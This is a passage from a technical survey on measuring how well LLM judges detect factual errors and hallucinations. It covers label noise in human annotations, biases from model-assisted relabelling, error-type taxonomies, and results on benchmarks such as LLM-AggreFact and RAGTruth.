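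The first two methods allow a rough capture-recapture estimate, since the researchers labelled the summaries before seeing anyone else's labels. Of the 54 summaries that the researchers or the freelancers marked, 24 were marked by both, which gives an estimated total of 62 (interval about 54 to 71). The third method raised the count from 54 to 60. Since people tend to overlook the same subtle errors, the true number could well be higher than 62.

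The missing labels had also made a judge look as good as an expert. Subbiah and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge that checks summaries claim by claim. Against the freelancers' labels, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 67%, and the researchers' own labels scored 69%. Against the merged labels, the judge scored 65% and the researchers 86%. The second comparison favours the researchers because the merged set includes every error they reported, but a developer with only the freelancers' labels could easily have concluded that the judge could replace experts.

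### Correct claims marked as errors

Careless annotators may instead mark errors where there are none. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid almost £800 for 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short promotional texts about hotels. They ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24% of the workers passed. In-house experts reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect workers marked details they could not quickly find in a long hotel description.

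*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports better results from 18 trained annotators working with long documents. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. That may be good enough for a benchmark with many errors. But suppose only 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong. If people misjudged 11% of the 980 correct claims, they would mark about 108 of them as errors, more than five times the number of real errors.

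A benchmark can still contain these wrong labels after its builders balance it. Suppose they take all 24 claims that people marked as errors in the 1,000-claim example and add 24 that people passed. The new set looks balanced, but 10 of the 24 claims marked as errors are correct.

Something like this may explain part of what Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements according to the original labels. Four language models checked each one. On 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three more model-based checks then discarded cases where the disagreeing model had reasoned poorly, and this left 344 examples for people to review. Two of the researchers read each example, at about four minutes apiece, and decided whether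 the model's reasoning was right and whether any point was debatable. The outcome was:

| Verdict | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example is ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

After the corrections and the removal of ambiguous examples, the number of statements labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly. In the AggreFact-CNN news summaries, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. Supported statements wrongly labelled unsupported were therefore a bigger problem here than missed errors, unlike in FINAL. The method may have contributed, because the checking models usually answered "supported" in doubtful cases and people reviewed only the examples where a model contradicted the label.

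The clean-up changed the ranking of judges. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and rebalanced the labels. The figure is not a full count even for their own sample, since nobody reviewed the other 80%.

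### When a label is arguable rather than wrong

Some disputed claims have no single right label. FINAL's reviewers found a summary that called an accident "serious" when the source said only that the injured needed hospital treatment. In another case, the source said it was time for an astronaut to leave the space station, and the summary said he had left.

Seo and colleagues sorted their 159 ambiguous examples by cause. In 38% the source was incomplete or indirect, and in 30% the wording had several readings. In 20% the answer depended on outside knowledge, such as the fact that the Red Devils are Manchester United, and in 10% it depended on how precise a number had to be.

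When errors are rare, arguable claims may outnumber real errors. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 claims are arguable and annotators mark half of those as errors. The labels then contain 15 arguable errors along with the 20 real ones. A judge that catches every real error and passes every arguable claim would have a measured sensitivity of 57% (20 of 35) because it is more lenient than the annotators.

Low agreement between annotators can come from carelessness rather than from arguable claims. In the hotel study, Schmidtová and colleagues compared the passages that two groups of workers had marked as errors in the same texts. F1 between the groups was only 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the groups also had to name the same type of error. Much of this disagreement was probably carelessness, since over half of the marked passages that were reviewed contained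 no error. Agreement this low is also very easy for an automatic judge to match. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o matched the workers about as well as they matched each other, although it marked around twice as many passages and often gave nonsensical reasons.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate carelessness from real disagreement mathematically. Let θ be the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only "error", only "correct", or both. A matrix **E** describes how often lapses of attention change those answers. Another matrix, **F**, describes which answer people pick when they find both reasonable but may give only one. The labels that a developer sees are then

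observed shares = **F** × **E** × θ.

If 70% of people choose "correct" and 30% choose "error", everyone may find both answers reasonable, two groups may firmly disagree, or some people may not have been paying attention. Yes-or-no labels don't show which of these is the case. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting people select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both answers are defensible.

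Allowing for more than one reasonable answer can change which judge a developer selects. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they chose using the usual agreement scores did up to 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. Whether a comment is toxic is usually more a matter of opinion than whether a claim is true, so the effect may be smaller for factuality judges.

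Some disagreements disappear once everyone applies the same definition. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had people label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. On 300 answers that two people labelled independently, kappa was 0.81. Automatic labels agreed with people much less, partly because many of them measured consistency with a short reference answer, so true extra details counted as hallucinations. For most combinations of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the prompt asked about factual correctness. Without trying this, a developer might have blamed the annotators or the judge for a badly worded task.

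Removing arguable claims, as Peisakhovsky et al. and Seo et al. did, gives a cleaner measure of whether a judge catches clear errors. But arguable claims will still appear when the judge is used, and how it treats them affects the published hallucination rate. Keeping them under a third label and reporting separately how many the judge flags is more informative.

### Letting a model help with the labels

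Model assistance revealed many errors that people had missed in FINAL, SummEval and StorySumm. It also takes much less work than rereading everything, since Seo and colleagues had to review only a fifth of their examples. But the corrected labels may favour the assisting model and similar models.

This happens even if the reviewers never make a mistake. Suppose people find a share *h* of the errors, the assistant has sensitivity Se, and the two find errors independently. The final labels contain every error that either found, so the assistant's measured sensitivity is

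Se ÷ [1 − (1 − Se) × (1 − *h*)].

If people find 14 of 20 errors (70%) and the assistant finds 16, the assistant's true sensitivity is 80%. But if the final labels include only the errors that people or the assistant found, and their misses are independent, its sensitivity will appear to be about 85%. An unrelated judge with the same true sensitivity would still score 80%. The assistant's advantage is bigger if it tends to miss the same errors as people. If the 4 errors it misses are all among the 6 that people miss, the final labels contain 16 errors and the assistant appears to have caught them all.

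FINAL has this weakness, because GPT-4o proposed the extra errors and was later one of the four models tested. It did not come first, so the advantage was evidently not decisive. Seo and colleagues left their four assisting models out of the ranking, which removes the most direct form of the problem, but related models may still benefit. People reviewed only examples where an assisting model contradicted the label, so every correction changed the label to an assisting model's answer. The corrections raised MiniCheck's F1 by 7.8 points, the least of the nine models, and o1's by 12.7, the most. These results don't show whether o1 had been right more often all along or just reasons more like the assisting models, one of which was another OpenAI reasoning model.

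Reviewers make mistakes, and a fluent explanation can lead them into one. In StorySumm, GPT-4 objected to a summary that called a character the victim of a curse. The freelancers accepted the objection because the curse had been aimed at her father, though she says in the story that it had cursed her too. Reviewers accepted such objections often enough that the hybrid method wrongly marked 15 faithful summaries as unfaithful.

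When their two reviewers could not agree, Atasoy and colleagues took a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two reviewers. If both models had contradicted the original label, their label always won, because their two votes and one reviewer's made a majority. Both models' measured accuracy rose by 2 to 9 percentage points after the review, but some of that gain may come from the voting rule. The rule can have affected only a minority of labels, because the reviewers agreed in 83% to 88% of cases before discussion.

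Several precautions from these studies take little effort. People can label the text before they see any model's opinion, as the StorySumm researchers did. Reviewers can then judge the model's candidate errors, mixed with claims it did not flag, without seeing its verdict or reasoning. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had two people review the same 150 examples, and they agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. This measures how consistently reviewers accept or reject candidates, but not how many errors are still missing. Using models from several companies to suggest candidates widens the search, but judges from different companies miss many of the same errors, and the models that suggest candidates should not be among the judges under test.

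Adding annotators also helps, but it mostly catches correct claims that were wrongly marked as errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes a scheme that starts with two annotators per sentence, raises the number to four or six if they disagree, and takes a majority vote. Two people who each wrongly mark 1% of correct claims will rarely mark the same one, so nearly every wrong mark causes a disagreement and brings in more annotators. An error that both overlook causes no disagreement and stays in the labels as a correct claim. If each misses 30% of errors independently, both will miss about 2 of the 20 errors in the example, and more if they tend to miss the same subtle ones.

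Seo and colleagues did not review the claims that both the people and the assistant passed, because a preliminary check had suggested that these contained few problems. But at a 2% error rate, a few problems may be a large share of all the errors. As with errors that no judge flags, the only way to estimate how many are left is to check a random sample. If careful annotators reread 300 of these claims and find no errors, up to 1% of the passed claims could still be wrong. In the example, that would be almost 10 errors, or half the real total.

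## Annotation schemes: classifying errors by type, severity and difficulty

Even perfect human labels give a sensitivity that holds only for the mix of errors in the validation set. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsupported additions (statements with no basis in the source) but only 40% of contradictions. If a set contains 80 additions and 20 contradictions, the judge catches 72 + 8 = 80 of the 100 errors. If it contains 20 additions and 80 contradictions, the same judge catches 18 + 32 = 50. In general,

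overall sensitivity = sum over all types of (the type's share of errors × sensitivity to that type).

Assuming a specificity of 95%, a developer who measured a sensitivity of 80% on the first set and used it to apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to output with the second mix would estimate an error rate of 1.2% when the true rate is 2%.

The detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) hides each word of a response, tries to recover it from the source, and flags the words it cannot confidently recover. This works for invented details but not for contradictions, because the source contains very similar text. Yamada and Arase tested the detector on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses in which annotators marked the wrong passages. Measured in characters, it caught 83% of the wrong text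 in answers to questions but only 38% in news summaries.

Contradictions made up about 7% of the wrong text in the answers and 34% in the summaries, and the detector caught only about one-sixth of them in each. If the mix of error types had been the only difference, the detector would have caught 63% of the wrong text in the summaries. It caught less because it found only 49% of the additions there, against 88% in the answers. The mix of error types therefore explains only part of the change in sensitivity.

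### From two types to seven

Researchers often call contradictions intrinsic errors and unsupported additions extrinsic errors. In the Moon summary, Armstrong's wrong age is an intrinsic error, and a remark about Michael Collins would be an extrinsic one.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors more finely, mostly by the part of the statement that is wrong. Their examples use a short text which says that the FDA, the US regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after the 2014 outbreak. It also says that scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA before they could show successful trials, and that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely in the year the text was written, although trials have started.

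| Type | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They say" a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely, when the summary has not mentioned any scientists |
| Discourse link | Scientists must show successful trials and then sequence the DNA |
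| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to have a meaning |

Crowd workers used these types to label 2,250 summaries written by models of the time. Entity and coreference errors were the most common in the CNN/DM news summaries, which average three sentences. Out-of-article and entity errors were the most common in the one-sentence XSum summaries. XSum had no coreference or link errors, because these need at least two sentences.

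The mix of error types also varies by subject. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers by one model, sorts errors into five broad types and 22 narrow ones. Factual contradictions account for 59% of the errors in geography and 93% in science.

Fine-grained error types are useful if some are much harder for judges to detect than others. In *ReFACT* (2025), a test on scientific text, every model was much better at locating a wrongly negated statement than a wrongly substituted term. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (Fu, Laskar and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested GPT-4 and two other models on summaries with the FRANK error types, but the linear correlations between the models' scores and human labels were too weak to compare across types, falling between −0.1 and 0.1 for every type.

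### Subtle errors and serious errors

RAGTruth combines the two basic types with a second distinction, between evident and subtle errors:

| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Most of the injured travelled by road; the response says a team airlifted them | A law bars "disparaging" trademarks; the response says "disqualified" |
| Unsupported addition | A restaurant offers takeout; the response adds delivery | A recipe calls for onions; the response says cooked onions |

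Niu and colleagues define evident contradictions as easy to verify without much context, but they also call the evident classes more severe, which is a separate property from how hard an error is to find. One of the additions they class as subtle gives a restaurant's happy hour as 4 pm to 7 pm when the source mentions no times. A customer who relied on it could easily arrive at the wrong time, while few diners would care that the onions were cooked.

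Subtle errors are usually harder for judges too, as Niu and colleagues found in 2024 for the detectors they tested. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a classifier called pplx had a sensitivity of 71% on RAGTruth, but 42% where annotators had marked all the errors as subtle.

Yamada and Arase's detector caught 83% of subtle additions and 76% of evident ones, which appears to contradict this, but the reversal comes from the mix of tasks. The detector did well on answers, which contained 84% of the subtle additions and 68% of the evident ones. In summaries, it caught 38% of subtle additions and 50% of evident ones. A breakdown by difficulty can therefore mislead in the same way as an overall figure if the mix of tasks differs between difficulty levels.

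*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) grades errors by whether a reader would mind them. Its benign class covers clear departures from the source that common knowledge or logic supports, such as the remark about Michael Collins. Its questionable class covers cases that people would judge differently, such as FINAL's "serious" accident. Its unwanted class covers all other errors, whether they contradict the source or add something false.

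The ranking of models can change depending on which classes count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted errors counted and joint seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too. The scale also mixes how certain an error is with how harmful it is. Bao and colleagues gave a summary with several errors the worst label among them, and they ranked questionable as worse than benign, so a doubtful error counts as worse than a definite but harmless one.

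*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools that answer questions about documents, sorts errors into three grades. Mild errors add doubtful superficial details to correct information, moderate errors are false but plausible, and alarming errors are fundamentally distorted or wholly invented. These grades measure how far a statement is from the truth more than the harm it could do, so a plausible but wrong drug dose would be only moderate.

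The simplest severity scale has two grades, major and minor. In FINAL's example about Philips, the police shutdown that never happened is a major error, and the unsupported claim that sales were a record is probably a minor one. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that first-pass annotators of medical text missed errors of both grades.

### Grading errors by what it takes to find them

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, define difficulty by the knowledge a reader needs. They studied 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, then planted similar errors in 1,100 passages and graded each by hand:

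| What a reader needs | Planted error | Original |
|---|---|---|
| The context alone | A chain's stores "decreased" from 306 to 693 | Increased |
| World knowledge as well | In a 2020 article, a banker to "President Obama" leaves Deutsche Bank | President Trump |
| More than world knowledge | A figure comparing the EU with the US is 31% | 24% |

GPT-5.4 was given six examples and asked to mark the wrong words without a source text or web search. It did best on errors that could be spotted from context and much worse on those that required world knowledge, which were the majority. It did fairly well on wrong units and misplaced zeros even when they required outside knowledge, probably because the results are often absurd, such as a record human body weight of 635 grams. Its overall F1 was 0.52 on the planted errors but only 0.17 on 147 errors from real corrections, so the planted errors were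 much easier to detect.

These grades apply to a judge that works from memory. A judge with web search can find the error about the president with one query, and can easily spot the wrong percentage if the original report is online. A judge given the correct article as a source text can find all three errors by comparison. A developer should therefore record where the evidence is as well as a grade of difficulty, because the location of the evidence doesn't change with the judge.

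### Five ways to write down an error

Annotators also need a format for recording each error, and the format affects how many errors they count. Peisakhovsky and colleagues compare five formats on the Philips example. In the source, Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate for a month and let the company carry on. The summary has three errors: it says that the sales were a record, that the company was Amazon, and that the police ordered it to stop operating.

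| Format | What annotators record | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Amazon" | Cannot mark the unsupported word "record" |
| Span | "record", "record number" or "record number of sales" | Several boundaries are defensible |
| Atomic fact | "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is wrong | Does not show whether the company, the police or the order is wrong |
| Question and answer | "Who was investigated?" "Amazon" is wrong | One answer can contain several errors, and the question can repeat one |
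| Free description | The summary names Amazon, but the police investigated Philips | Two descriptions of one error need matching |

Atomic facts, the same unit as the claims in the earlier sections, have a further drawback for measuring sensitivity. All three wrong facts in this example mention Amazon, so a judge that detected only the wrong company would flag all three. It would appear to have detected every error, although it had missed the invented record and the reversed police decision.

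For spans, the score depends heavily on how strictly boundaries must match. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) give an example where one prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, entities or whole sentences. They also scored each annotator against the majority of the others on 154 texts that several people had annotated. The average F1 was 0.29 when boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when the score counted shared characters. They propose a more forgiving score that accepts any prediction inside a marked passage, but a judge could get a perfect score by flagging a single character of each error.

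Describing errors in free text avoids the boundary problem, but a second judge must then decide which descriptions match. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used GPT-4o for this, and it had 95% precision and 92% sensitivity compared with human matching.

### How judges did on FINAL

Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to list every inconsistency in FINAL's summaries. These are the results with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning:

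| Model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 66% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 68% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% | 59% | 0.56 |

Four out of five summaries in FINAL contain errors, so precision would be far lower on ordinary output, where errors are rarer. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also ran the test with a perfect filter that removed the error-free summaries. Comparing the two runs suggests that the models raised about 0.6 to 0.9 false flags per error-free summary, though some of these may be real but unlabelled errors.

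The models missed more errors when they had to decide whether a summary contained any before listing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sensitivity fell from 67% to 51%, while its precision rose to 76%.

The researchers then sorted 150 missed errors per model. True but unsupported statements were the largest group for every model, making up 102 of GPT-4o's 150. To check whether these errors were missed because they were true, the researchers replaced the true detail with a similar false one, such as a different city, and GPT-4o caught 88% of the altered versions. It might also have caught some of the originals on a second attempt, but probably far fewer. A developer who cares only about factual correctness would not count these 102 statements as errors.

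Among 100 false alarms per model, the two most common kinds were flagging omissions and failing to draw a simple conclusion from the source. For example, one model failed to match "a Japanese spacecraft" with "the Hayabusa2 probe".

### How well people agree on the classes

Annotators agree less about the class of an error than about whether there is one:

| Dataset | What annotators had to decide | Agreement |
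|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Whether a sentence contains an error | Kappa 0.58 |
| FRANK | Which type of error it is | Kappa 0.39 |
| RAGTruth | Whether a response contains an error | 91.8% of responses |
| RAGTruth | Which passages are wrong | 78.8% of passages |
| FaithBench | Consistent or unwanted | Alpha 0.75 |
| FaithBench | The same, with benign errors counted as consistent | Alpha 0.68 |
| FaithBench | The same, with questionable as a third class | Alpha 0.58 |

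Alpha is similar to kappa but allows for more than two annotators. Because the measures differ, only figures for the same dataset are comparable. FRANK's 0.39 covers only sentences that all three workers marked as wrong, which are presumably the clearer cases. In FaithBench, agreement was sometimes as low as zero before the annotators discussed their labels, although most were specialists. Discussion does not always help, and *Beyond Majority Vote* reports that even adjudicators may fail to agree on medical errors.

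### What each extra class costs

About 60 errors are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points. Doing this for each of six classes takes 360 errors, or at least 18,000 randomly drawn claims at a 2% error rate. Labelling them at the pace of the HalluHard students would take 1,500 hours. Even if the classes are equally common, some will fall short of 60 errors by chance, so a 90% chance of reaching 60 in every class takes roughly 23,000 claims. With 60 errors in each class, a comparison would still detect the difference between a true sensitivity of 80% on one class and 60% on another only about two-thirds of the time.

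Error types are rarely equally common. In HalluTruthQA-4K, invented facts make up 11% of errors, so collecting 60 of them at a 2% error rate would take about 27,000 claims. The two rarest of its five types together make up less than 3% of errors, so even if they were merged into one class, collecting 60 examples would take about 115,000 claims.

A developer could measure the judge's sensitivity to each class on a benchmark full of errors, estimate the mix of classes from a much smaller sample of everyday output, and combine the two with the formula at the start of this section. The result is reliable only if the judge is as sensitive to each class in everyday output as it is on the benchmark. For Yamada and Arase's detector, applying this method to the results on answers would have given a predicted sensitivity of 63% on summaries, but the true figure was 38%.

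The recorded mix of error types may also be wrong if annotators overlook some types more than others. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a re-annotation of RAGTruth that marked another 3,540 passages as wrong. Of these, 39% were generalisations beyond the source and 25% were numerical or logical errors. In one numerical error, the source reports 100 people ill (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response gives 100 passengers and 5 crew.

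### Which fields to record

With so few errors, a validation can support only a few broad classes. Contradictions, false additions and true additions are worth keeping separate. Sensitivity can differ considerably between these types, as Yamada and Arase's detector shows for contradictions and additions, and GPT-4o's results on FINAL show for true and false additions. Separating true additions also lets a developer report consistency and correctness from the same labels. RAGTruth has a similar marker for statements that may be true although the source doesn't mention them, and it covers 13.5% of the marked passages.

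Severity needs only two grades, major and minor, defined for the product in question. The separate label for arguable claims stays off this scale.

The number of annotators who independently found an error is probably a better measure of its difficulty than their ratings of how subtle it is. Counting them requires no extra labeling if two people already label each claim. The count will not always match how hard the error is for a judge, since people can easily spot a true addition that a judge accepts.

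The fourth field records whether the evidence is in one passage of the source, in several, outside the source, or nowhere. It shows whether the judge could have found the error with the material it had. If a judge that reads only search snippets misses an error whose evidence is in a footnote, the remedy is better retrieval rather than a better model.

Recording type, severity and difficulty separately reduces the number of claims annotators must label, because each error counts towards the estimates for all three. Estimating sensitivity for each of three equally common types takes about 9,000 claims, and the same errors can then be regrouped by severity or difficulty. Estimating it for every combination of three types, two grades of severity and three levels of difficulty would take 54,000.

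Most of FRANK's seven types can be merged. Relation, entity and circumstance errors are all contradictions, and annotators often disagree about which is which. *FRSUM* (2022), a later study of summarisation, grouped coreference, link and grammar errors as "other" because they were rare. Grammar errors can probably be dropped for current models. Coreference and link errors are riskier to drop, because Pagnoni and colleagues found that they made up a larger share of the errors in the better models of 2021, and they can only occur in texts longer than a sentence. If annotators recorded when the evidence is spread over several passages, they would capture many of these errors without a separate type. If they also described each error in a sentence, the developer could split a merged class later, for example if the judge turns out to miss mainly wrong numbers.

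## Benchmarks of errors that models actually made

A developer who cannot collect 60 errors of each class can test the judge on errors that other people have already labelled. Several public benchmarks consist of natural errors, which models made without being told to while summarising a text or answering a question. These errors are realistic, but they come from models that were current when the errors were collected, and a judge today has to check output from much newer models.

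### What LLM-AggreFact contains

LLM-AggreFact is a collection of such datasets with a public leaderboard. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) built it from ten existing datasets, and the leaderboard now includes RAGTruth as an eleventh. Each item pairs a claim with a source text and a human verdict. The collection excludes HaluEval and SummEdits because a model was instructed to write their errors, and FActScore because its annotators may have checked claims against different articles from the ones a judge would see.

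Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, give the number of errors in each part of the test half:

| Part | What people checked | Items | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers, news summaries and business descriptions | 16,371 | 1,269 | 8% |
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of about three sentences | 558 | 57 | 10% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 150 | 19% |
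| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions in 32 fields | 3,702 | 731 | 20% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 172 | 24% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 299 | 27% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 790 | 41% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 273 | 49% |
| WiCE | Sentences from Wikipedia | 358 | 247 | 69% |
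| FactCheck-GPT | ChatGPT's answers, split into single facts | 1,566 | 1,190 | 76% |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 1,310 | 77% |
| All | | 29,320 | 6,488 | 22% |

An item is usually a sentence, which typically contains two to four minimal checkable claims. In AggreFact-CNN, an item is the entire summary.

These benchmarks count any claim without full support as an error, so many of the "errors" are not false statements. In REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, the evidence was retrieved after the model answered, and a true claim counts as an error if the retrieved passage does not cover it. Contradictions are rare in all the benchmarks, so the scores mostly reflect how well a judge catches added information that the evidence does not contain. WiCE contains no model errors, since people wrote its sentences.

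The total of 6,488 errors is large, but some of the component datasets contain few. Comparing two judges whose sensitivities differ by 10 points requires about 228 errors, under the assumptions used earlier. AggreFact-CNN and the two TofuEval datasets each contain fewer than that, and a developer of a summarisation tool would most want to use these three.

### Whose errors they are

Every model behind these texts dates from 2023 or earlier. The AggreFact summaries come from BART, T5 and PEGASUS, specialised systems older than ChatGPT. The other parts use models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and the first Mistral. Ageing was already a problem in 2024, when Tang, Laban and Durrett kept only the AggreFact summaries from its newest group of systems because earlier work had found errors in those summaries harder to detect.

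A judge's sensitivity on RAGTruth is mostly its sensitivity to the mistakes of Llama 2 and Mistral, although RAGTruth has the lowest share of errors and so looks closest to everyday output. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) breaks down RAGTruth's validation half by model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got 0.6% to 3.5% of claims wrong, depending on the task, while the smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B got 7% to 25% wrong. If all six models contributed the same number of claims, the two GPT models made less than a tenth of the errors.

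### Scores in 2026

The leaderboard ranks judges by balanced accuracy, averaged over the 11 parts with equal weight. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the best published average in November 2026 was 79.5%, by nimble-v4-max. In 2024 GPT-4 led with 75.3% on the ten original parts, where nimble-v4-max now averages about 78.4%, a gain of three points in two and a half years. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 scored 59.2%, and none of the six leading published systems scores above 60.6%. Language models improved greatly over the same period, so the labels are probably a major reason these scores are still low. Re-annotation had already found many wrong labels in such benchmarks.

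GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, puts questions about each claim to up to three other judges and combines the answers. It scored 79.51%, 0.06 points ahead of nimble-v4-max. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 errors, so each one caught adds 0.08 points to the overall average. GauntletScore caught 33 of them and would have come second if it had caught 32. Hobbs and Hinson call the two systems statistically indistinguishable. They also point out that the test labels are public, so any judge on the leaderboard may have seen them in training.

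On RAGTruth, where errors are fairly rare, ranking by balanced accuracy favors a judge that raises many more false alarms. GauntletScore has a balanced accuracy of 87.8%, against 85.8% for Reader A, one of its component judges. GauntletScore catches about 150 more errors than Reader A but raises about 1,200 more false alarms.

### Judges with the same score flag different claims

Godbole and Jia re-examined five judges on the validation half of LLM-AggreFact, splitting RAGTruth into its four tasks to make 14 datasets. The two strongest judges were GPT-4-turbo, with an average balanced accuracy of 76.2%, and Bespoke-7B, a small checker, with 77.4%. In the appendix, where RAGTruth counts as four datasets, GPT-4-turbo leads by 76.9% to 76.7%. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, Bespoke-7B's training data came from Llama 3.1 405B.

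The two judges often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims both judges flagged by the number at least one flagged. The overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. It was lower on the nine datasets where fewer than a quarter of claims were wrong than on the other five.

Some of that drop follows from the lower error rate alone. If two judges have 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity and their mistakes are independent, the overlap is 61% when half the claims are wrong. It falls to 13% when 2% are wrong, because most flags are then false alarms and the two judges usually raise them on different claims. A developer who reads one judge's flags to learn what a model gets wrong would see a largely different list with the other judge.

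Judges with similar scores can also differ in how they balance missed errors against false alarms. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 68%, while Bespoke-7B had 67% and 53%, so their balanced accuracy was nearly the same. (Godbole and Jia define sensitivity and specificity the other way round, so the figures here are swapped.) Each of these two judges had a gap of more than 20 points between sensitivity and specificity on half the datasets.

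Sensitivity varied widely across datasets. GPT-4-turbo caught 29% of the errors in AggreFact-CNN and 86% of those in FactCheck-GPT. Even within TofuEval, where the same project labelled summaries from the same group of models, GPT-4-turbo caught 41% of the errors in summaries of interviews and 70% of those in summaries of council meetings.

Newer judges show the same pattern. Hobbs and Hinson compared Reader A with Reader C, an unnamed general-purpose frontier model, on a sample of 2,992 claims. The two judges had similar balanced accuracies, 78.7% for Reader A and 79.6% for Reader C, but Reader C caught 80% of errors, compared with 68% for Reader A, and had nearly twice the rate of false alarms.

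### Error rates of whole systems

Developers mostly use judges to estimate how often a system is wrong, so Godbole and Jia compared each system's error rate according to the judges with its rate according to people. The judges were off in both directions:

| System and task | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answers from web passages | 0.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.7% |
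| GPT-3.5, news summaries | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, answers from web passages | 3.6% | 21.0% | 26.2% | 32.3% |
| BART, news summaries | 17.9% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| An unnamed TofuEval model, interview summaries | 19.2% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4, expert questions, evidence found afterwards | 22.1% | 52.8% | 74.8% | 86.3% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to current models, and in them every judge overestimates by a factor of about two to eleven.

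The disagreement is larger when whole responses are scored. People found an error in 49% of the interview summaries by the unnamed model. GPT-4-turbo flagged 19% of them and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 79%, although their balanced accuracies on that dataset were nearly equal, at 68.5% and 68.8%.

In the two rows about web passages, the judge's specificity did not carry over from one model to the other, even though the task was the same. Bespoke-7B flagged 4.3% of GPT-4's claims, so its specificity on them was at least 95.7%. It flagged 26.2% of Llama 2 70B's claims, and at most 3.6 points of that can be real errors, so its specificity there was below 77%. A developer who measured specificity on GPT-4's answers and used it to correct the flag rate for Llama 2 would report an error rate of at least 23% instead of 3.6%.

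Godbole and Jia tried several such corrections with Bespoke-7B on RAGTruth. They calibrated the judge on one model's output, applied the result to the other five models, and repeated this for each model in turn. The table gives the average distance from the true error rate, in percentage points:

| Task | No correction | Correcting with the judge's measured rates | Threshold set to remove bias | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
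|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers from web passages | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

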